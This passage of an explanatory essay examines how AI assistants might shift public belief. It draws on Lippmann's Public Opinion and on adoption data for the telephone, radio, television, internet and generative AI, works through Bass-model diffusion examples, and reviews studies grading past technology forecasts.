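# Forecasting how AI assistants will change what people perceive and believe, from the record of earlier media

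## What is being forecast, and why past media are used

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and do tasks for their users. The term also covers the AI-written answers that search engines such as Google and Bing now place above their links. People use these systems to learn about taxes, wars, illnesses and elections, and researchers, companies and governments want to know how that will affect public belief. AI assistants are only a few years old, so forecasters draw on the history of older media, especially the telephone, radio, television and the internet.

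The forecasts are about perception, meaning the picture people have of the parts of the world they do not see for themselves, which are nearly all of it. A woman who rents a flat knows her own rent and perhaps the rents of a few friends. She can learn whether rents are rising across the city, and why, only through an intermediary, which is a person, institution or system that selects or rewords what reaches people about events they do not witness.

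### Acting on pictures

The American journalist Walter Lippmann gave the classic account of why intermediaries matter in *Public Opinion* (1922). The book opens on an ocean island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. No telegraph cable reached the island, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, while they had gone on behaving as friends. Lippmann adds that most Europeans had been in the same position for days or hours, making goods they could not ship and planning careers that were about to vanish.

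Lippmann argues that the real environment is too big, too complex and too fleeting for anyone to know directly, so people build a simpler model of it, which he calls a pseudo-environment. They act on this model, but their actions have consequences in the real environment, which causes trouble if the two differ. Lippmann does not assume that the model is false, since it can be anything from a hallucination to a scientist's deliberate simplification. The model governs what people attempt and hope for, but what they achieve depends on the real environment. For example, if an AI assistant persuades a city that a tax will raise rents, that belief may decide a vote on the tax, but it will not by itself determine what happens to rents.

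A later chapter applies this to newspapers. Every copy, Lippmann writes, is "the result of a whole series of selections" about what to print, where, and at what length, and the editor who makes them rarely sees much of the events. The paper's reliability depends on whether somebody keeps a record of what happened. Stock prices and election returns are reported accurately because there is a system for recording them. On motives, working conditions or (in 1922) unemployment, reporters have no such record and must judge for themselves, and interested parties supply their own accounts. Lippmann cites a count by New York's newspapers, from shortly before the First World War, of about 1,200 press agents working in the city.

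Lippmann argued all of this from cases and measured nothing. The book doesn't estimate how far any one intermediary shifts people's picture of the world, which is the number a forecaster needs.

### One question, three intermediaries

Suppose a city council votes for a new property tax, and the woman with the flat wants to know whether it will raise rents.

If she relies on a newspaper, she cannot ask it about rents. A reporter covers the vote because it is a definite event, and the article takes up the question about rents if the reporter or the editor thinks it will interest readers. The landlords' association and the tenants' union both have press officers with an answer ready. The reporter chooses among their statements and words the article, and the editor sets its length, place and headline. To check the article, she can see whom it names, buy a rival paper, or watch for a correction.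 She also knows that everyone who bought that edition read the same words, so an economist who thinks they are wrong can say so in public.

With a search engine, she asks the question herself. Ranking software picks about ten web pages, using criteria that the company's engineers set and site owners try to exploit. Each page is still in its author's words, so she may find the landlords' association, a newspaper and an economist's blog one above another, and she has to reconcile them. Seven in ten US adults get news through search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026).

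A page of search results tends to keep disagreement visible. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems. For questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer, Google's top ten results all leaned the same way just 16% of the time. It is less clear how much of this disagreement users take in, since they often look no further than the top three results.

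An AI assistant gives the user one newly written text, and both the software and publishers affect which sources it draws on. The software may search the web or rely on what the model absorbed in training. In one comparison, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o drew on an average of less than one web page per question, while the search service Perplexity Sonar drew on 14. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews (the summaries above the links) and its assistant Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, all of which block the software Google uses to gather material for Gemini. On average, only 18% of the sources returned for a query by either ordinary search or the AI Overview appeared in both.

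The model produces the wording, within rules that a company writes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules, including one to assume an objective point of view. Applying that rule to a tax on landlords takes judgement. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions much like hers, and a third of the AI Overviews on them opened with a yes or a no, compared with about 6% of Gemini's answers. Her first impression could depend on which of the two Google products she happened to use.

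Unlike a newspaper reader, someone using an AI assistant can reply, so she also influences the wording of what she reads. Among people who get news from chatbots, the most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%), and a third ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

She can check an AI Overview against its sources, though it shows only three unless she clicks for more. They are worth following up. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that journalists who assessed more than 3,000 AI answers found serious sourcing problems in a third. She could also ask again. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no questions after five minutes, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on the system. Those were systems of September 2025, and newer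 ones may do better. But newer systems still compose the text when she asks, and her neighbour may never see the same one. This matters less if both texts make the same points, and some evidence suggests they do. Over two months, the AI Overviews changed most of the pages they cited, but the range of topics they covered stayed largely stable.

In practice the three intermediaries overlap. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, so a person who thinks she is using a search engine is often reading an AI assistant's answer. The assistant's answer on the tax may reword a newspaper article that itself reworded a press release.

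### Four quantities

"What will AI assistants do to us?" contains at least four forecasts, and people often take evidence about one for evidence about another.

Reach is the share of a population that uses a medium at all in a stated period, such as a week. Intensity of use is how often those people use it and for how long. Uses are what people do with the medium, such as writing a cover letter or asking about a tax. Changes in daily life include displacement, the time or attention that a new medium takes from older media or other activities. Changes in belief are the hardest to define because they come in two forms. The average answer to a question such as "will the tax raise rents?" can shift, or the spread of answers can change. A narrower spread, as people's views of the world grow more alike, is called convergence, and a wider spread is called fragmentation.

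Correctly forecasting how many people will use AI assistants is little help in forecasting what they will use them for. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports a survey in which about half of respondents across six countries used AI systems weekly, while 9% used them for news. In the United States, 65% of adults never get news from chatbots, according to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*. A forecaster who had correctly predicted weekly use, but assumed that all those users would get news from AI, would have overestimated news use by a factor of more than five.

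It is also hard to predict which sources AI assistants will displace. Simon finds that people who use AI for information report cutting back on search engines more than on news, although news sites might have seemed the likelier source to lose time to assistants. A change of habit also need not change a belief. If our renter would have read "probably a little, after some years" in both the newspaper and the assistant's answer, switching from one to the other leaves her belief unchanged.

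Some invented numbers show how quickly the steps shrink an effect. Say half of adults use an assistant, one in ten of those asks about the tax, one in three of the askers gets an answer that differs from what she would otherwise have heard, and one in five of those changes her mind:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0033

That is about one adult in 300. If each of the four guesses is double the true value, the product is sixteen times too high. But the effect isn't limited to people who use AI assistants, since someone who has never opened one may read an article by a reporter who consulted one.

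The four also differ in how well they were recorded, a problem that Lippmann's unscored baseball game describes fairly well. Telephone companies counted subscribers from the start, but regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. For printing, the telegraph, the telephone and the first years of radio, there are therefore no representative surveys of what people believed before and after.

### Earlier media as a reference class

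A publisher who wants to know how long a textbook will take can study the author's plan or look up how long the last thirty textbooks took. Those thirty textbooks are a reference class, a set of past cases that gives a forecaster a starting estimate to adjust for whatever is special about the new case. The starting estimate is useful because it reflects the kinds of unforeseen delays that plans leave out.

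For AI assistants, earlier media are the obvious class. They stood between people and distant events, they spread through whole populations, and contemporaries made confident predictions about them that anyone can now compare with what happened. These are the usual members, with the approximate date at which each became available to a public:

- Printing with movable type in Europe: about 1450, in Johannes Gutenberg's workshop in Mainz
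- Telegraph: 1844, when Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore
- Telephone: 1876, the year of Alexander Graham Bell's patent
- Radio broadcasting: 1920, when the station KDKA in Pittsburgh began scheduled programmes
- Television: 1936, when the BBC began a regular service in London
- The web: 1991, when Tim Berners-Lee opened it to users outside the laboratory CERN
- Social media: early 2000s, with Facebook starting in 2004
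- AI assistants: November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT

Some of these dates are debatable. Radio could just as well be dated from Guglielmo Marconi's wireless telegraph in the 1890s, which would make its spread look much slower.

The forecaster also has to choose the reference class. An AI assistant belongs among consumer software, reference works such as encyclopedias, and arguably human advisers such as librarians and doctors. Each class would give a different starting estimate, and no statistical rule determines which class is right.

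The list is also short, with only seven media before AI assistants. Even if something happened with all seven, there would be real doubt about the eighth, because a tendency that holds only 65% of the time would still produce seven out of seven about once in twenty tries. Nor are the seven independent, since the American radio networks NBC and CBS went on to run television, and social media developed on the web. All seven were successes, and the list usually omits failures such as the videotex services of the 1980s, which sent pages of text to screens in the home and which few households outside France took up. Leaving out the failures makes wide reach look more certain than it was.

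A partial remedy is to count places or people instead of media. Television is a single case, but it arrived in hundreds of towns at different times, and each town can provide some evidence of its effects. How much this helps depends on the kind of evidence.

Adoption records, such as subscriber counts and household surveys, measure reach and little else. Researchers can use archives of old predictions to check how often contemporaries were right, a method called retrospective technology assessment. Company records and users' own accounts are the best sources on uses that the makers did not plan, because they can record behavior that no survey writer thought to ask about. Community studies and household surveys describe how evenings, visits and family routines changed when a medium arrived, though many other things were changing in the same years. Where some places got a medium earlier than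 others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, researchers can treat the difference in timing as a natural experiment and estimate the medium's effect on knowledge or votes. Controlled experiments randomly assign people to see a message or not, which makes them the cleanest test of whether it changes minds, but they usually cover a short period and people who have been given a reason to pay attention. Usage logs, surveys and audits cover AI assistants directly and are good for finding out what people ask and what answers they get. Arguments from analogy help a forecaster decide which earlier medium deserves the most weight, but not how large an effect to expect.

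## Adoption records: how fast earlier media and AI assistants spread

Reach has the longest record of the four quantities, including telephone companies' subscriber counts and US census figures on radio ownership from 1930. The table below uses American figures, which are the most complete. It shows how many years each medium took to reach a fifth, a half and four-fifths of the population, counting from the first product or service aimed at ordinary people. The last row covers generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), a slightly broader category than AI assistants.

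| Medium | Starting point | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878, first exchange where subscribers could call one another | about 30 | 68 | 84 | Households |
| Radio | 1920, KDKA's first scheduled programmes | 7 | 11 or 12 | 20 to 27 | Households |
| Television | 1945, US factories start making sets after the war | 6 | 9 | 13 | Households |
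| Internet | 1995, commercial traffic allowed | 2 | about 6 | about 20 | People of all ages |
| Smartphone | 2007, Apple's iPhone | under 4 | about 6 | about 12 | Adults |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | under 2 | 2.5 | not reached by August 2026 | Adults aged 18–64 |

The telephone and television shares come from the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003), whose data begin in 1920, when 35% of households already had a telephone. The date for 20% telephone adoption is rougher because it relies on an estimate in Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* of 19 million telephone users in 1908, when the country had about 89 million people.

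The radio data has gaps, which another Census Bureau table, *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*, partly fills. For 1930, that table gives both 13.75 million households with radios and the census count of 12.05 million, because its sources differ. The year radio reached 80% of households is just as uncertain. The 1940 census counted radios in 28 million of about 35 million households, or 80%, but the 2003 table, which uses figures from an advertising trade body, gives 73% for that year.

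The internet dates are interpolated from figures in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The smartphone dates are based on Pew Research Center polls, which found that 35% of adults owned a smartphone in 2011, 56% in 2013 and 81% in 2019.

### The starting date

Each number in the table depends on the starting date chosen, so the fact that the numbers mostly get smaller down the table doesn't by itself show that each new medium spreads faster than the last. Counting television from the BBC's 1936 service would add nine years to its row, and counting smartphones from IBM's Simon, which went on sale in 1994, would add thirteen. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticized a chart on the news site Vox that counted from each technology's invention. Counting from invention makes older media look slow, as dating radio from Marconi's wireless telegraph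 would.

Hannemyr traced a famous claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet four. Around 2000, the claim appeared in marketing books, scientific papers and parliamentary debates. Writers applied it to the United States, Asia or the whole world, but the numbers hardly changed. The earliest version Hannemyr found was a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which the US Department of Commerce put into words the following year.

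Hannemyr then counted again, dating the start of radio to 1920, television to 1945 and the internet to 1989, when companies first sold access to the American public. All three passed 50 million American users within ten years, with radio reaching about 56 million, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. The internet was the slowest as a share of the population, even though it started with about 400,000 American users in 1989 and gained some 8 million more when services such as America Online connected to it in the mid-1990s.

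Hannemyr could not explain Morgan Stanley's figures and called them "balderdash", but Census Bureau counts suggest where they came from. The number of households with a radio passed 50 million in 1960, 38 years after the graph's starting date for radio, 1922. The number with a television passed 50 million in 1963, 13 years after the graph's starting date for television, 1950. So Morgan Stanley probably counted households for the older media and individual people for the internet. By 1960, 94% of households had a radio, so the 38 years mostly measured how long the United States took to have more than 50 million households.

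Comparisons with AI still contain errors of this kind. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) dates 65% television ownership to late 1950. According to the Census Bureau's table, 23.5% of households had a set in January 1951, and the share did not reach 64.5% until January 1955. In this case the correct date makes AI's adoption look even faster by comparison, but a reader had no way to know whether the error overstated or understated AI's lead.

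### Counting the users of generative AI

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming set out to measure AI use in a way that allowed comparison with older technologies. In August and November 2024 they surveyed just over 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 through the online panel of the survey company Qualtrics. The panel is not a random sample, so they weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labor market.

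Bick and colleagues also borrowed wording from the government survey, which in 1984 asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. They asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a matching question about use outside work. Respondents first read a short definition that named ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney.

The economists counted anyone who answered yes to either question as a user, which came to 39.6% of respondents. In a second online panel, the figure was 40.7%. People who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology, so the economists also compared their figure for ChatGPT alone, 29%, with a Pew survey that sampled from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew had found 27% some months earlier, so the panel's figure is probably not much too high.

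About 20% of Americans used a personal computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and about 20% used the internet in 1997, two years after its starting date of 1995. The PC's starting date is debatable because three popular computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977. Counted from then, the PC reached 20% in year seven. Bick and colleagues say they chose their starting dates partly on ChatGPT's advice.

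The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 45% for the same late-2024 surveys. The economists revised the figure without surveying the respondents again, because they had changed their view of their questionnaire. It had asked people whether they had heard of generative AI and let those who said no skip the rest.

In August 2025 Bick and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting a new sample. One group got the old question order. The other was asked first about use, and people who said they did not use generative AI could then give never having heard of it as the reason. The share counted as having heard of generative AI was 79.6% with the old order and 88.4% with the new one. Among those people, about the same share in each group used it. The economists suspect that some people had said they had not heard of it because they hoped this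 would shorten the survey. Scaling 39.6% up by the ratio of 88.4 to 79.6 gives about 44%, and the full reweighting, which also accounts for age, education and employment, added five to six points.

The correction assumes that people answered the questions the same way in 2024 as in 2025. That seems reasonable, because the share claiming to have heard of generative AI under the old order was almost identical in both Augusts. Still, the order of two questions made a large difference, equal to about half a year's growth at the time.

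With the correction applied throughout, Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* rises every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The newest figure, in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, is 60.8% for August 2026, the first fall. Use at work fell further, from 45.2% in the economists' *Adoption Rate for Work* series to 40.5%. A nearly five-point drop is too big to be sampling error alone, but it is unclear from a single quarter whether workers stopped using AI or something in the survey changed.

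Comparing this series with television from the same level of adoption avoids having to choose a starting date. In January 1953, 44.7% of households had a television, and 21 months later about 62% did, interpolating between yearly figures. Generative AI went from 44.6% to 61.8%, also in 21 months. AI therefore gained its lead over television in its first two years and has since spread at about the same pace.

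### The S-curve and the Bass model

Television adoption followed an S-curve, the usual pattern for new media. The share of households with a television rose by 14.5 percentage points during 1950, by about 11 a year in 1952 and 1953, and by just over one in 1959. Growth slows once most people have adopted because few are left to persuade.

The early part of the S is slow for a different reason, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass put into a simple model in 1969. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so around that time, expressed as a yearly rate, is:

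p + qF(t)

The number p represents adoption that doesn't depend on what others do, perhaps prompted by an advertisement. The number q represents imitation, and its effect grows as F(t) grows. For example, one household might buy a television in 1948 out of curiosity, while another might buy one in 1955 because its neighbours have one.

Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are close to the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found in a 1990 review of 213 applications of such models. At launch the yearly rate is 3%. Once a tenth of eventual adopters have joined, it is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.1, or 6.8%. The number of new adopters at any moment is this rate multiplied by the share still to come, 1 − F(t). One factor rises while the other falls, so the number of new adopters climbs to a peak and then drops. The peak comes at:

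t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

At that point the share who have adopted is (1 − p/q) / 2, or about 46%. With pure imitation the peak would come at exactly half, but the people who adopt without waiting for others make it come slightly earlier.

F(t) is a share of *eventual* adopters, so to convert it to a share of the population, a forecaster must multiply it by a ceiling, the proportion of people who will ever adopt. This ceiling is often what the forecaster most wants to know. Predictions of what a whole country will believe depend heavily on whether 65% or 90% of adults end up using AI assistants.

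### Whether early figures reveal the ceiling

Suppose a medium really is heading for 90% of the population, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. A forecaster has three yearly figures and wants to rule out a ceiling of 65%. The forecaster doesn't know p and q either, and slightly higher values with the lower ceiling produce nearly the same start:

| Year | Share with a 90% ceiling (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | Share with a 65% ceiling (p = 0.041, q = 0.415) |
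|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 58.7% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 58.2% |

The first three data points are not enough to determine which ceiling is right. The predictions for those years differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point, while a survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about one point at this level. Even in year five the gap is barely visible. A forecaster could choose between the ceilings by borrowing p and q from other products, since a 65% ceiling with the original values would give only 9.8% in year three, but the choice would then come from the borrowed values.

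Generative AI is much further along its curve, but its adoption figures still fit very different ceilings. The surveys by Bick and colleagues put adoption at 44.6%, 54.5% and 60.8% in the third quarters of 2024, 2025 and 2026. If, for simplicity, imitation is assumed no longer to matter, each remaining eventual user has the same chance of starting every year. A ceiling of 65% with a yearly chance of 53% then gives 44.1%, 55.2% and 60.4%. A ceiling of 90% with a yearly chance of 20% gives 44.8%, 53.8% and 61.1%. Both fit the surveys to within a point, which is less than each survey's margin of error of about a point and a half.

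For August 2027, the version with the lower ceiling implies about 63% and the one with the higher ceiling about 67%, so one more year of surveys might begin to show which is closer, provided the questionnaire doesn't change again.

Gaps between groups raise the same difficulty. DiMaggio and Cohen argue in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* that without a model of how a technology spreads, nobody can tell whether an inequality seen at one moment will last. In 1960, 55% of homes in Mississippi had no telephone, compared with about a fifth nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables*. The gap had closed by 2000, some 120 years after the first telephone exchange opened. In 2024, about 40% of American workers with degrees used generative AI at work, compared with about 20% of those without. The gap for PCs was almost the same in 1984.

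### When people give a medium up

In the Bass model, nobody stops using what they have adopted. The telephone is the best-documented exception. According to the Census Bureau's series, 41.6% of US households had a telephone in 1929 and 31.3% had one in 1933, so about a quarter of the households with telephones lost them in four years. The share did not pass its 1929 level until 1942, then climbed to 80% by 1962.

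The decline in household telephones lasted longer on farms. Fischer (1987), in *Technology's Retreat*, reports that one million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had one lost it. The farm decline began in the 1920s, but it doesn't show in the national figures because the share of all households with telephones was still rising through that decade.

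Farm telephones ran into several problems at once. Crop prices collapsed after the First World War, so the farm depression started nearly a decade before the general one. Many rural lines belonged to small mutual companies that farmers had set up, often with cheap equipment, and these lines needed expensive repairs when their members had least to spend. Cars made it easier to reach town or a neighbour, and radio brought weather forecasts and market prices that farmers had previously got by telephone. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the telephone had become worse value for farmers even though it worked on the same principle as before.

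Radio, by contrast, spread quickly through the worst of the Depression. The Census Bureau counted 10.25 million households with a set in 1929 and 19.25 million in 1933. One likely reason is that a family could save a monthly bill by giving up its telephone, while a radio cost almost nothing once the family owned it.

The share of American households with a telephone eventually rose to more than twice its earlier peak of about 42%, but a forecaster who fitted a curve to the data in 1933 could easily have concluded that 42% was the ceiling. The dip in AI use in August 2026 is similarly weak evidence of how widely AI will eventually be used.

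### Why generative AI needed so little time

The PC provides a rough test of how much cost mattered, because employers bought the computers people used at work, while families had to buy their own. Bick and colleagues found that work use of generative AI after two years (27%) was about the same as work use of PCs after three (25%). Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for PCs. So in their original data, nearly all of AI's lead came from use outside work. The corrected figures in the journal version put AI ahead at work as well, but by a smaller margin than outside work.

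ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch and runs on devices people already owned. A household needed a computer, a modem and a subscription to get the internet in 1996, and a wire to the house to get a telephone in 1900. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming calls computers and internet access "base layers". On this view, AI spread quickly partly because of the forty years of spending that came before it. The remaining obstacles have little to do with money. When Verasight asked non-users for their reasons, only 3% mentioned cost, while 48% had not found a use for AI.

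Companies can also add AI to products that people already use. In the 2024 surveys, 14% of respondents had used AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. Search engines go further by showing people AI summaries they didn't ask for. In the survey by Eddy, 77% of US adults see such summaries, well above the share who say they use generative AI.

The Bass model fits this kind of spread badly because it describes people deciding one at a time whether to adopt something, partly by watching each other, whereas Google can turn on AI summaries for a whole country at once. Forecasts of how many people will choose an AI assistant can use the older curves, but the number who will read AI-written answers depends much more on what a few companies decide to do with their products.

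### What reach leaves out

Surveys of AI use in 2026 vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reports that 75% of American adults have used generative AI at some time. That figure comes from a trade association for technology companies and includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found in February that 51% of adults do not use chatbots at all. Pew's sample includes people over 64, who use AI less and whom Bick and colleagues leave out.

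Even surveys of the same quantity give different results. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% had used AI in the past week, in a poll published in April. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) cites Edison Research surveys that found 52% in February and 65% in May. The series by Bick and colleagues rose only four points between the first and second quarters, so some of Edison's 13-point rise probably comes from the survey rather than from increased use.

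The older records count households rather than individuals, so one television put a whole family in the total. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 57% of adults told the Census Bureau that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Bick and colleagues found that 52% to 55% of individuals were using it at around that time. The difference is small, which is some reassurance about comparing AI with television in one table.

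Reach also counts a person who asks one question a week the same as a person who asks fifty a day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of working-age adults had adopted AI by May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users were active every week but only a quarter every day, so daily users were about 15% of working-age adults. The contrast is sharper at work, where 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026 but used it during only 5.3% of all work hours, according to Harvard University's tracker.

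For forecasting beliefs, how often people use AI may now be a more useful measure than how many people use it, because frequency can keep rising after the number of users has levelled off. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Over roughly the same months, the share using it at all rose by only three points. Pew had already found 24% using chatbots daily in February, so the exact level is doubtful, and the increase should be checked against a second survey before anyone extrapolates from it. If the direction is right, a forecaster who tracked only the number of users would have seen adoption slowing and missed that many users were coming to rely on AI every day.

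Company totals also have limits. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, about one person in seven. ChatGPT alone had 300 million in December 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that the share of US adults using ChatGPT grew from 34% to 44% in a year, an increase of fewer than 30 million people, so most of the growth has been in other countries. Some of those countries have no series like the one by Bick and colleagues, and the American curve may be a poor guide to them.

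## Archives of predictions: what people expected of new media and where they were wrong

When only a few thousand Americans had telephones, writers were already predicting their effects on crime, courtship and the postal service. Researchers have since checked such predictions for several media, in studies called retrospective technology assessments. The results help forecasters judge how far to trust predictions about AI assistants, and which kinds to distrust.

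### Collecting the predictions

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool set the pattern in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which covers 186 predictions from the telephone's first 65 years. The researcher picks a period and a set of publications, copies out every statement about the future, and records who made it and what it claims. Pool sorted the claims into four types. For AI assistants and a city's property tax, they might look like this:

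- Type A, a use: people will ask AI assistants about taxes.
- Type B, a use and its effect: people will ask AI assistants about taxes, so councils will find taxes harder to raise.
- Type C, an effect of wide use in general: once most people have an AI assistant, voters will be better informed.
- Type D: anything else.

Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and that few people did so. Alexander Graham Bell did. In March 1878 he wrote to British investors describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. He compared this to the gas and water pipes that cities already had, and listed the customers to approach first, including bankers and merchants. Telephone exchanges developed much as he described. But Bell's example may make forecasts in general look more accurate than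 they are, because his associates went on to build the system he was predicting.

In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani applied Pool's scheme to predictions from 1993 to 1995, when the web first reached the public. Their team at Elon University catalogued 244 predictions from the *New York Times*, *Wired*, other publications and *Being Digital*, a book by the MIT professor Nicholas Negroponte. Most came from people with a stake in the internet. Predictions about the telephone had mostly concerned economics, but these were more often about the exchange of ideas and how free access to information would affect democracy.

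Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions because most were too vague to measure. Their archive is good evidence of what people hoped and feared in 1994, but it can't show how often the predictions were right.

### Why the success rates differ

Several researchers have tried to measure how accurate past technology forecasts were. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and compared the accuracy they found with a much lower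 figure from Fye and colleagues (2013).

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies expected in 11 years or more | Arrived close to the predicted year | 14% |
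| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A working system existed somewhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the studies' different tests. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would pass if the technology arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail their test, but Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. They also left out statements too vague to assess and did not ask whether anyone had adopted the technology.

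Graders can disagree even about a single list. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions came true, counting 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more that were off by a year or two. The blogger Dan Luu checked a list that a supporter had cited for this figure and judged 7% of the predictions correct. Partial credit also makes a large difference. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, a generous standard for a book about the whole twentieth century.

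Some of the variation seems to come from the subject. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with under about half in every other field. He argues that by 1967 these technologies had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Luck could also explain the pattern. If each of the study's nine fields had 11 forecasts, and every forecast had a 45% chance of coming true, the best field would score 80% or more about one time in eight. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in a separate set of forecasts, 87% for information technologies and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour, which makes luck less likely.

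This is encouraging for anyone predicting what AI assistants will be able to do, but less helpful for predicting what people will believe. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the two highest-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list were cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Neither concerns what people would think once they had these technologies. Wise found that under half of all the predictions he studied were correct, and that those about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. A forecaster should therefore start out doubtful of any confident claim about what AI assistants will do to public opinion.

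Wise found that predictors' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Luu concluded nearly the opposite, that the accurate predictors were people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. But he had picked these people from memory because he already thought they had done well, so Wise's evidence is stronger on this point.

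Forecasters have also been far too confident. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations that were supposedly very likely to happen, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of those claims. Muehlhauser considers several readings of this statement and concludes that they expected nearly all of the innovations by 2000, but fewer than half arrived by then.

### Right device, wrong use

The best-known mistaken predictions about new media fall into four groups. People foresaw a device but were wrong about how it would be used, foresaw a change but got the date wrong, wrongly expected a medium to bring peace and democracy, or expected harm that did not come.

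The telephone is the standard example of a medium whose use was wrongly predicted. In its early years, many people thought it would carry performances to an audience. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes an 1876 demonstration where Bell recited Hamlet's soliloquy over the line, and an early transmission from Boston to New York of an organist playing "Yankee Doodle". In 1893 the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas opened a telephone newspaper in Hungary, which offered news, stock prices and reports from parliament during the day, and plays, concerts and lectures in the evening. It eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers, so the idea did work as a business there.

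People who expected to hear concerts by telephone were right that families would want entertainment delivered to their homes. But radio later provided it without a wire to each listener, and the telephone became mainly a means of conversation. A grader could mark their predictions wrong about the telephone or right about broadcasting. A similar mistake about AI assistants would be to identify a real demand, such as having someone explain the news, and assume that a chatbot will meet it.

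### Right direction, wrong date

Negroponte guessed in the mid-1990s that a billion people would be online by 2000. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 400 million were online in 2000 and about a billion in 2005. His date was only five years too early, but his figure for 2000 was two and a half times too high, because a modest error in timing produces a large error in the number of users when adoption is on the steep part of an S-curve.

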